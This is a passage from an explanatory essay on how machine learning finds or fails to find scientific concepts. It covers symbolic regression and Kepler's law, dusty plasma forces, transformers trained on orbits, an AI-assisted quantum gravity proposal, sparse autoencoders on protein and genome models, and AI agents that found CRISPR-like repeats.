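Later work therefore added other criteria. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) requires variables that change smoothly over time, so that people can study the motion as a flow between states. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) measures interpretability directly, using two scores. The first is mutual information, which is how much a machine's variable reveals about a human one. The second is how closely a formula can reproduce the machine's variable. Both are sensible tests on a pendulum, but mutual information favors variables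 that resemble those people already have, so it would give a low score to a useful new one. Nobody can compute it for the fire.

### Trading accuracy against length

Once the variables are settled, symbolic regression can search for the law. It builds formulas from variables, numbers and operations such as addition, scores them, alters and recombines the better ones, and repeats. A long enough formula can always fit the data perfectly, so the score has to penalise length.

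For example, the program could be given the four inner planets' distances from the Sun, a (0.387, 0.723, 1 and 1.524 times Earth's), and their orbital periods, T (0.241, 0.615, 1 and 1.881 years). A formula's score could be its average error in years plus 0.01 for every symbol it contains, so lower scores are better. The data would not include Jupiter, which has an orbital period of 11.9 years.

| Formula for T | Symbols | Average error | Score | Prediction for Jupiter |
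|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.153 | 0.163 | 5.2 years |
| 1.46a − 0.39 | 5 | 0.058 | 0.108 | 7.2 years |
| a^1.5 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.030 | 11.9 years |
| Cubic with four fitted constants | 13 | 0 | 0.130 | 8.3 years |

The cubic passes through all four planets it was fitted to, but it misses Jupiter badly and gives Saturn a negative orbital period. The selected formula, a^1.5, is Kepler's third law. Any penalty between about 0.00003 and 0.07 per symbol selects the same formula, so its exact size hardly matters here. With noisier data, that range can be much narrower, and the researcher's choice of penalty may decide the result.

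Kepler's law does not explain why more distant planets take longer to orbit. Newton's explanation needs mass and force, which are not in the orbital data. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to add such concepts as it goes. The system works through simulated mechanics experiments with balls and springs, uses symbolic regression to look for relations among the measurements, and stores useful quantities in a library for later searches. For instance, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a particular spring. It recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from noisy data.

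This goes further than the table above, because later laws use concepts that were not among the original measurements. But the researchers chose the experiments and the ways the system could define new concepts, and they knew which laws they hoped it would find. The result shows that a program can accumulate concepts in a domain that people have already arranged for it.

### Correcting an assumption about dusty plasma

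The strongest case of learning something new from real data used machine learning more modestly. A dusty plasma is a gas of ions and electrons containing small floating solid particles that pick up electric charge. Yu and colleagues studied one in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They swept a sheet of laser light through a vacuum chamber, filmed the particles with a high-speed camera, and reconstructed each particle's path in three dimensions.

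They then built Newton's second law into the model. For each particle i,

mass × acceleration = (forces from the other particles) + (force from the surroundings) − (drag from the gas).

The model had to learn each part from the particle paths. The researchers allowed particles to differ from one another, and did not require the force of particle A on particle B to be equal and opposite to the force of B on A. In a dusty plasma it need not be, because ions stream downwards past each particle and gather below it. A lower particle can then be attracted to the one above while still repelling it. (The ions carry the missing momentum, so Newton's third law survives for the system as a whole.)

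The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations. Yu and colleagues also used it to infer the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. This second check matters more because a model could easily fit the motion and still get the masses wrong.

That accuracy let them test two of the field's assumptions. Standard theory makes a particle's charge proportional to its radius. A particle with eight times the mass of another of the same material has twice the radius, so it should carry twice the charge. The inferred charges increased with size, but not in that proportion, and the relationship changed with plasma conditions. Standard theory also assumes that the distance over which the plasma screens out a particle's charge depends only on the plasma. In the model, it also depended on the particle's size.

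Physicists could use these results immediately because the model expressed them in terms of charge, mass and distance. This was also a limitation, because the model could not have proposed a better concept if charge had been the wrong one. The corrections come from one laboratory's apparatus, and researchers cannot check them against known forces in a real plasma. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) describes an attempt to recover such forces from simulated data, where the true forces are known.

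### Accurate orbits without gravity

Yu and colleagues gave their model the form of Newton's law in advance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that only learned to predict motion would find the law unaided. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 20 billion tokens of data from simulated solar systems. Tokens are the small units into which such networks divide their input. The transformer predicted the planets' paths very accurately.

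To see what it had learned, they devised an inductive-bias probe. Many different rules can fit a small set of examples, so the way a learner extends the examples to new cases reveals which rules come naturally to it. The probe has four steps:

- Choose a candidate account of the world, which specifies the state behind each input. For orbits, this is Newtonian mechanics, with its masses, positions and velocities.
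- Create small new tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state.
- Train the network briefly on each task.
- Examine its answers for new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by state, it should treat two inputs alike when their states match and tell them apart when they don't.

For the orbits, the new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet after seeing a few examples. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, because it would already be using something like force. The transformer did badly. Vafa and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on its predicted forces. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned nonsensical formulas that differed between samples of solar systems. One had the form cos(cos(c·m₁)), where c is a constant, so the force did not depend on distance.

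A model can predict orbits without any notion of gravity, and so can a much simpler rule that doubles a planet's position today and subtracts its position yesterday to get its position tomorrow. This rule assumes that the planet moves in a straight line at constant speed, with no force acting on it. For Earth, the prediction is off by about 44,000 kilometres, or 0.03% of the distance to the Sun. Replacing the factor of 2 with 2 cos ω, where ω is the angle the planet covers in a day, makes the rule exact for a circular orbit, however many days ahead it predicts. The factor is about 1.9997 for Earth, and the first three positions are enough to calculate it. But the rule contains no mass, distance or force, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy.

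High accuracy on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a good representation, since many representations give the same answers to that kind of question but different answers to others. William Farr's elevation formula, for example, predicted cholera deaths well but could not have predicted what would happen if a water company moved its intake. Among AI models, Vafa and colleagues found that those which did better on their probe also did better when retrained for new tasks that relied on the same underlying account of the world.

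The probe tests only for the account that the researchers chose, so a network that had found an unfamiliar but equally good description could fail. Contradictory force laws make that unlikely here. The network may also have held information about forces that brief retraining did not bring out.

The failure may come more from the network's design than from learning by prediction. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and finds that a few changes to its training make a large difference. When the network was given a long stretch of the orbit, it tended to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. When it was given only the most recent positions, its internal numbers came to represent forces. Someone who already knew that the future depends on the present state had to choose that restriction, but it is a much weaker hint than the equation that Yu and colleagues built in.

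### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the answer or could compare the model with an experiment, but researchers in quantum gravity can do neither. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have no accepted way to combine it with quantum mechanics. The usual method starts from a fixed background spacetime and treats gravity as small ripples on it, whose quanta are called gravitons. At higher levels of precision, the calculations produce infinities that nobody can remove.

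On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposed method for quantizing gravity, which he had developed with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) works with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime between a flash of light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later event. The surfaces that the light traces are called null cones. In general relativity, the data on a surface must satisfy equations called constraints. Chandrasekaran solves the constraints on the null cones first, and turns the freely chosen data that remain into quantum variables. He then joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their shared boundaries and summing the contributions of all possible states there.

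He claims that these sums are always finite. As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons and gets a finite answer, although the usual expansion in powers of G, the strength of gravity, gives an infinite one. That can happen in principle, as a toy example (not his calculation) shows. The integral

∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + x)(1 + Gx)] = ln(1/G) / (1 − G)

is finite for any G between 0 and 1. But someone who expanded it in powers of G before integrating would get ∫ dx/(1 + x) as the first term, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran also claims to recover the accepted formula for the entropy of black holes, and Einstein's equations as an approximation at low energies.

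Few of the concepts are new. The paper credits earlier work for describing a solution by data on null cones, and for the extra variables that record where a region's boundary lies. Wieland (2025) had already built a quantum description of gravity on such surfaces in *Quantum Geometry of the Light Cone*. The best candidate for a new concept is a gravitational clock, whose reading is a measure of length along a light ray from near the diamond's earliest point to the corner where the two cones meet. In four dimensions, gravitational waves distort the beam and change the reading, so a limit on the reading also limits the waves. Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of limited size therefore has only finitely many independent quantum states. But seven months earlier, Freidel and Kirklin (2026) had used a "dressing time" as a quantum reference frame on light rays in *Gravitational null rays*. If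 the argument holds, the new part seems to be using the clock to limit the number of states.

It's unclear how much of this came from GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran credits it with help on several calculations and proofs over months of work that used about 400 million tokens, but he has not disclosed what it did in each one, according to *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. His employer, OpenAI, supplied the computing power. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in October he described how he had worked on a different project. There he chose the question and the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered, while AI agents developed calculations, explored alternatives and revised arguments. If he worked the same way here, the concepts are mostly his, but nobody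 outside the project can tell.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, gave a clearer account of another paper written with GPT-6 Astra. In a statement reproduced in the blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he says that he proposed the strategy and refined it over several rounds with the model and outside experts, and that the model led the resulting proof.

### How physicists have responded

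The most detailed criticism comes from Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the classical part, solving the constraints on null cones, looks sound. His objections concern what follows:

- Physicists can solve the constraints in more than one way before moving to quantum mechanics. The resulting theory probably depends on the choice, and the paper does not check this.
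- General relativity gives the same physics whatever coordinates one uses. The paper adopts this symmetry as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms.
- The black hole entropy does not come from counting microscopic states. It relies on the claim that a region has finitely many independent states, and the proof of that claim assumes a finite quantity equivalent to what it sets out to show.
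- The argument for recovering Einstein's equations uses a quantum operator for energy that the paper never constructs.

The third objection is the most serious for the concept of the clock because the finite number of states is the clock's main result. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the paper describes one step in the argument for states inside the diamond as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven. The paper also covers only spacetime without matter and offers nothing measurable today.

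Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They concluded that, of the 21 obstacles, the paper solves a minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. The list covers difficulties of the whole approach, although some news reports described them as problems the agents had found in the paper. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work, and he is developing a rival theory. His own objections are specific enough for other physicists to test without trusting him or Claude.

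Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the paper as worthless in the comments on his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He gave no technical objection, but said that he had seen thousands of similar claims come to nothing and that he distrusts OpenAI's announcements about physics. A reader replied that the paper's introduction explains its ideas clearly. Woit's reasons may justify not spending a week on the paper, but they don't show whether its argument works.

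Others were less absolute. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that the paper makes no testable predictions and overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought it contained work that would once have taken years. As 张 reports, Kajuri also saw some progress in it, but doubted that a similar paper would have attracted such attention before AI. By 30 November the paper had not been peer-reviewed, and the theory remains unconfirmed.

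Physicists find it much easier to check an AI system's answer when the question belongs to an established theory. In early 2026, a group including Andrew Strominger of Harvard asked OpenAI's models about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula and an internal model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand. According to OpenAI, the formula also satisfies a standard step-by-step equation for such processes and behaves as expected when one particle has very little energy. Matthew Schwartz, another Harvard physicist, supervised Claude through a long calculation in a similarly established theory.

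Models have become very good at this kind of work. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, organised a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. The first marking gave it nearly 90%, but when the researchers asked it to compare its answers with theirs, it found subtle errors in theirs.

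If that skill carries over, Chandrasekaran's calculations are less likely to contain a routine slip than to start from a flawed assumption, and Oppenheim mainly objects to the assumptions. The test cannot settle whether they are sound, because every problem in it came with the right concepts and had an answer to check against. Raju does not plan to write another set of problems. He thinks models can still explore open research questions, but those questions cannot serve as a test.

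## Biology: concepts read out of models of proteins, genomes and cells

Biology has few laws like Kepler's third, which links two quantities and holds for every planet. A human cell makes thousands of different proteins, many of which affect one another, and no short formula predicts what the cell will do next. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) calls the language of biology "far messier" than the mathematics of physics. Kohli leads scientific research at Google DeepMind and sees AI as the natural translator of that language, so he has an interest in the comparison, but few biologists would dispute it.

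Biology has few laws, so biologists depend heavily on categories, many of which are conventions they are still revising. A "cell type" once meant a group of cells that looked alike under a microscope. Now that instruments can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell, researchers have split many of the old types and argue about whether others are points on a continuum. The "function" listed for a gene is often just the first one that somebody tested for.

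The vocabulary also has gaps. Motifs are short recurring patterns of amino acids that do a particular job, such as binding to another molecule. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 of them in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. A missing concept may therefore do more harm in biology than elsewhere. William Farr had data on London's water but interpreted it as evidence about vapours, and biologists with billions of protein sequences could easily be making similar mistakes.

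### How a sparse autoencoder works

Biologists write a protein's amino acids as a string of letters. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that these models are trained to predict letters hidden at random in such strings. Evolution tends to preserve the letters that a protein needs, so a model that predicts well must have learned something about structure and function. ESM-2 is a widely used model of this kind. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is trained on DNA instead and predicts the next letter. Neither model is trained with labels for genes or binding sites.

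These models may have learned less than their accuracy suggests. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that have changed together during evolution, rather than the physics of folding.

For each letter, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, h. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one concept. The usual explanation is superposition: the model needs more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them again, using only a few items from its dictionary at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its standard form:

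encoder: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The encoder turns h into a longer list, z, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each entry of z measures how strongly one dictionary item is active. The decoder multiplies each item's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activity and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises activity, usually by adding up the entries of z. The researcher sets the balance between the two by choosing α. In a common variant called TopK, the encoder keeps the k largest entries.

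Suppose h = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first item at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both options reconstruct h perfectly, but the penalty is 7α for the pair and 5α for the third item, so training favours the latter. That item, called a feature, is a candidate concept. Choosing it assumes that the simplest description, the one with the lowest penalty, is also the meaningful one.

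### Labelling the features of ESM-2

A new feature has only a number, and somebody has to work out what it detects. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the known parts of proteins. They took the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers, and expanded the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and scored each match:

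F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on amino acids with the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but Simon and Zou instead counted the share of labelled regions that contain at least one correct activation. The reason is clear from feature 7653, which marks two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect, but the labelled regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so under the normal definition its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. The new definition raised its recall and F1 to 1. This avoids penalizing features that are more specific than the database's labels, but it also means that two features can get the same label while detecting different things.

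In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 for some concept, both in the proteins used for matching and in a separate set. At most 46 of the model's own neurons (the individual numbers in h) did so. The proportions are closer, at about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons, because the dictionary has 32 times as many features as there are neurons. The count of matching features is not entirely settled, since a later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309.

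A control experiment shows more convincingly that the biological features depend on what ESM-2 learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained autoencoders on the shuffled model. These yielded hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for Swiss-Prot's biological concepts, whereas the real model yielded features for 143 concepts.

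So far this is rediscovery, since every label came from a database. The procedure also favoured rediscovery, because Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot. They could therefore have discarded an autoencoder that had learned many useful but unfamiliar concepts.

Some apparent mistakes were more interesting because they pointed to missing database labels. Feature 939 activates on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif somewhere in that protein, so the feature had probably found a gap in Swiss-Prot. InterPro confirmed a similar gap for a feature that detects part of a family of protein-cutting enzymes. Biologists already had the missing knowledge in both cases. Simon and Zou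 also used a feature to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, a new hypothesis that they say needs further work to validate.

Swiss-Prot annotations matched fewer than a fifth of the features across the layers, so Simon and Zou asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe 1,200 of them from examples. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins, and the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. Claude predicted only each feature's highest activation in a protein, so it could do well by recognising the protein's family without knowing which amino acids the feature marks. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* notes that this kind of labelling still relies heavily on experts.

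These dictionaries have grown quickly. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), researchers have used a newer model with 6 billion parameters to calculate 16,384 features for all 6.8 billion proteins in a public atlas. Biologists will be able to check very few of these results by hand.

### Viral DNA in Evo 2

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, worked with the Arc Institute to train autoencoders on Evo 2. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that the team tried several of the smaller version's 32 layers and concentrated on layer 26, which had the most interesting features on first inspection. Some features matched established concepts: the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and the helices and sheets into which those proteins fold, although Evo 2 processes only DNA. The *Nature* version of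 *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* adds another established concept, the sites where gene-controlling proteins attach.

Feature 19746 in Evo 2 responds to prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to CRISPR spacers, pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections, even after the researchers scrambled the spacers' letters. They took this as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. But it also means that the feature can be active where there is no viral sequence. The feature picked out some regions that standard software had not marked as viral but that contained typical prophage genes, which makes them reasonable candidates for new prophages.

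In a later independent test, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, applied the feature to 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It worked cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded mainly to other DNA. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers scored 0.680, and the conventional program geNomad scored about 0.79. These results confirm that the feature carries information about prophages, but geNomad is better for finding them.

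### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The boldest claim so far comes from Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that built a DNA model named Pleiades. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades reads these fragments along with their methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had already trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how, in 2026, the two companies looked inside that classifier.

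The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and traced which features most affected the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised them, because earlier work had linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

They then built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. They started with 2,478 candidate variables, made up of seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They repeatedly resampled data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and kept the 11 variables that nearly always proved useful. For comparison, they built classifiers from other measurements in the same way, then tested all the classifiers on 25 people from another study. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a classifier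 gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Cancer researchers already use fragment length, so it is not a new concept. The autoencoder helped identify which familiar variable deserved attention, which Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage". That could still be valuable, since researchers have too many possible variables to test them all.

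The evidence is thin, however. With only 25 people in the test, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether fragment length beats methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect how the samples were collected and not the disease, for instance if one group's blood had been kept longer in the laboratory. The length-based classifier failed on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests it may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned quirks of the Alzheimer's data would probably fail there too.

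Goodfire's marketing in *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a bolder claim than the early proof of concept described on its research page. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades itself detected 89% of early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's cases, but that figure does not show whether fragment length is the reason. The test on the 25 people was a first check by the same team, so the biomarker remains a hypothesis without independent confirmation. Goodfire says that larger studies are under way.

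### Different runs, different dictionaries

These features may be the model's own concepts, or the autoencoder may have invented them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features had only 30% of their features in common. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

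Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had learned one pointing in a similar direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This figure may be higher partly because GPT-2 is a smaller model and the autoencoders had fewer features. More importantly, deleting the features that recurred almost every time harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many of those that almost never recurred. The features that almost never recurred tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words.

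The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of GPT-2's latent representation, so they were not just noise. The nine Alzheimer's features may behave similarly. Another run could divide the range of fragment lengths at different points and produce nine other features that still share the concept of fragment length. If so, researchers should look for what groups of features have in common before naming individual ones.

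### When data can identify a concept

The trouble with random starts is part of a more general problem, which statisticians call identifiability. Suppose a test detects a certain protein in half the cells of a sample. The sample may contain equal numbers of two cell types, only one of which makes the protein, and the test may be perfect. Or three-quarters of the cells may make the protein and the test may miss it in a third of them, which also gives ¾ × ⅔ = ½. A cell that tests negative certainly doesn't make the protein in the first case, but there is only a 50% chance of that in the second. Repeating the test on fresh samples cannot show which explanation is right.

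Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give an abstract version of this example in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They describe the numbers inside a model as the result of a process that mixes hidden concepts. Finding a unique set of concepts requires assumptions about both the concepts and the mixing. Each set of assumptions still permits some ways of redefining the concepts, and their method finds the redefinitions that both sets permit. If these are all harmless, such as reordering the concepts, the data are enough to identify the concepts.

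For concepts that combine by simple addition, statisticians have long known two sets of assumptions that work:

- Independent component analysis requires the concepts to vary independently, with at most one following a bell curve. If they all follow bell curves of equal width, one can rotate the whole set of concepts without changing the data.
- Dictionary learning requires only a few concepts to be active at a time. The concepts' directions must be different enough that no small group can stand in for another, and the data must include enough different combinations.

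Sparse autoencoders rely on something like the second set of assumptions, which biological data may not satisfy. Genes that work together tend to be active together. A dividing cell goes through a continuous cycle, so any split into separate stages is partly arbitrary. If an assumption is false, an algorithm could return the same wrong dictionary every time.

### Testing features by changing them

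Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by altering it. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 a short sequence containing a glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. At the first glycine only, they increased the activation of features that respond to this repeating pattern, and ESM-2 became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position too. Altering features for glycine in general affected predictions only at the position where they were changed. So the first group of features does carry the repeating pattern. Collagen is an easy case, though, and Goodfire reports only early signs of success at steering Evo 2 in this way.

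Laboratory measurements can test whether a feature matters outside the model. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make many altered proteins and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with labelled features. Proteins lost more function when a mutation weakened a feature's activity at more positions. The researchers had not used the laboratory results to train or label the features, so this is good evidence that the features reflect real properties of proteins.

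Replication also helps. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained autoencoders on protein models and used the features to generate hypotheses. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from many runs, kept the most stable, and built dictionaries that reconstructed the model's activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries. But a stable feature can still have a bad label. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, describe it as difficult to tell at scale which features are reliable enough for annotating proteins, and check candidates against more than 20 sources.

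### Virtual cells and simple baselines

Some researchers hope to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Geneformer and scGPT are early steps toward this, each trained on gene activity in at least 30 million cells.

A good virtual cell should at least beat a simple guess. Suppose that biologists have measured the effects of altering gene A alone and gene B alone. The simplest prediction for altering both is the sum of the two effects, which ignores any interaction between the genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models, including Geneformer and scGPT, with baselines of this kind and found that none of the seven did better. The choice of score may matter, because most genes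 barely change in such experiments, and an average over all of them favors predictions of little change. But a model that captured how genes control one another ought to beat simple addition when two genes interact.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) suggests one reason for the failure. Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched known biology, such as cell division or immune signalling. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 of Geneformer's labelled features one at a time, the median effect on genes that fitted the label was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. By this test, Geneformer uses these features.

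He then tested whether they also reflect how genes control each other. He used data from experiments that turn down one gene at a time in living cells, including the genes for 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned what each factor controls, features linked to that factor's targets should have responded specifically. That happened for only 3 of the 48, and for 5 when he trained the autoencoders on cells from more tissues. Kendiukhov concludes that the models contain information about which genes tend to be active together but little about which gene controls which. Gaps in biologists' lists of targets may explain some of the 43 remaining failures, but probably not all of them.

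Genome models have faced a similar challenge. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies in which these models did no better than untrained copies, and argue that the tests were too easy to show a difference. In their own test, which was to tell viral from bacterial DNA, training raised one model's score from 0.418 to 0.979. But the best model was worse than geNomad at finding prophages in whole genomes.

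## From a pattern in biological data to a mechanism and a treatment

A feature that responds to viral DNA, like the one in Evo 2, can show biologists which sequences to study. They still have to find out what the DNA does and whether that knowledge could help a patient. Getting from a pattern to a treatment takes four steps: noticing a regularity, naming it, explaining its mechanism, and using the finding to treat patients. Each step needs its own evidence, but announcements often merge them.

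CRISPR has been through all four stages. In 1987, researchers in Osaka noticed unusually regular repeats in the DNA of a gut bacterium but did not know what they were for. The repeats were named CRISPR in 2002. Biologists realised in 2005 that the sequences between the repeats came from viruses, and showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist those viruses. In 2012, they learned how to direct the cutting enzyme Cas9 to any chosen piece of DNA. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine, for two inherited blood disorders, in late 2023.

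On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with repeats that resemble CRISPR's.

| Step | CRISPR | The system Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the pattern | 1987 | 2026, though a Copenhagen group says it was studying the enzymes from 2022 |
| Naming it | 2002 | Two rival names |
| Explaining the mechanism | 2005–2012 | Not yet |
| Using it in patients | Approved in 2023 | Not yet |

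Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the find as the latest in a line of oddities that changed biology. The earlier ones are restriction enzymes, which made gene splicing possible; a heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring, which became the basis of PCR; and CRISPR itself. But these examples don't show how likely a new oddity is to become useful, because all of them did, and nobody keeps a list of the oddities that didn't.

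### How Claude found the repeats

The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In bacteria, they often work with a partner protein and with RNA made from nearby DNA, so unusual DNA near the gene for a reverse transcriptase can point to an unknown system. Biologists normally search for such systems with software that collects relatives of a known one and sorts them by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this method misses anything unusual that those features don't cover. An expert reading the DNA might notice it, but experts can't read billions of sequences.

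Yoon and colleagues, all of Anthropic, asked Claude to search a collection of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for interesting new examples. About 950 agent sessions ran for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to 20, with a detailed report on each.

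The search used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme. That is too few to study each one closely, so ordinary code presumably did most of the sorting. Only one enzyme in 10,000 reached the final list, and nobody knows how many of the rejected enzymes were equally interesting.

While reading the DNA beside an odd reverse transcriptase gene from a jumbo phage, a bacteria-infecting virus with an unusually large genome, one agent noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, form an array that belongs to the same genetic system as the reverse transcriptase and a partner gene of unknown function. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's recognition of the pattern to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This helps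 explain how Claude detected the repeats, but not why it treated them as important.

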